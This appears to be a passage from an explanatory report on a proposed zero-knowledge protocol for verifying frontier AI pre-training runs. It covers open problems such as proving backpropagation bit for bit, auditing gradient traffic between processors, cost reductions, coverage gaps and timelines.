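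Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be the missing proof of backpropagation in native floating point. The necessary parts exist in theory, since the backward pass uses the same multiply-adds, tables, roots and divisions as the rest of the step. The first target is a small language model with at least a million weights, whose proved gradients must match the graphics processor's bit for bit. If this failed for a fundamental reason, they would have to redesign the protocol.

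The network record is also hard to link to the calculation, because when processors add up their gradients, the cables often carry partial sums, in a format that depends on the communication software's settings. The auditor needs an agreed rule for finding a given number in that traffic, and a device that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second. Cankaya thinks devices on these fast internal links would probably have to record random samples of the traffic, and prefers to monitor the slower links that connect the machines to the outside.

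Several improvements could reduce the computation needed for the proof itself. A better circuit might need only 30 to 50 constraints per multiply-add, which would roughly halve that computation. The rounding-tolerant sumcheck described earlier could reduce it by a factor of 10 to 100, by the paper's estimate. If developers trained with 8-bit integers and exact sums, Freivalds' algorithm would work and small changes could no longer go undetected, but no frontier model uses such integers for all of its pre-training.

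The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, the proof must also show that each token went to the right experts. For reinforcement learning, it must show that the model generated the answers it learned from. The design also needs further work to cover training across several datacentres.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, by mid-2029, if cryptographers, hardware engineers and machine learning researchers make progress in parallel. They expect special verification chips to take six to ten years. One of the three wrote in a Manifund grant application, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), that if the follow-up research fails, the most likely reason is that no protocol is both secure and affordable.
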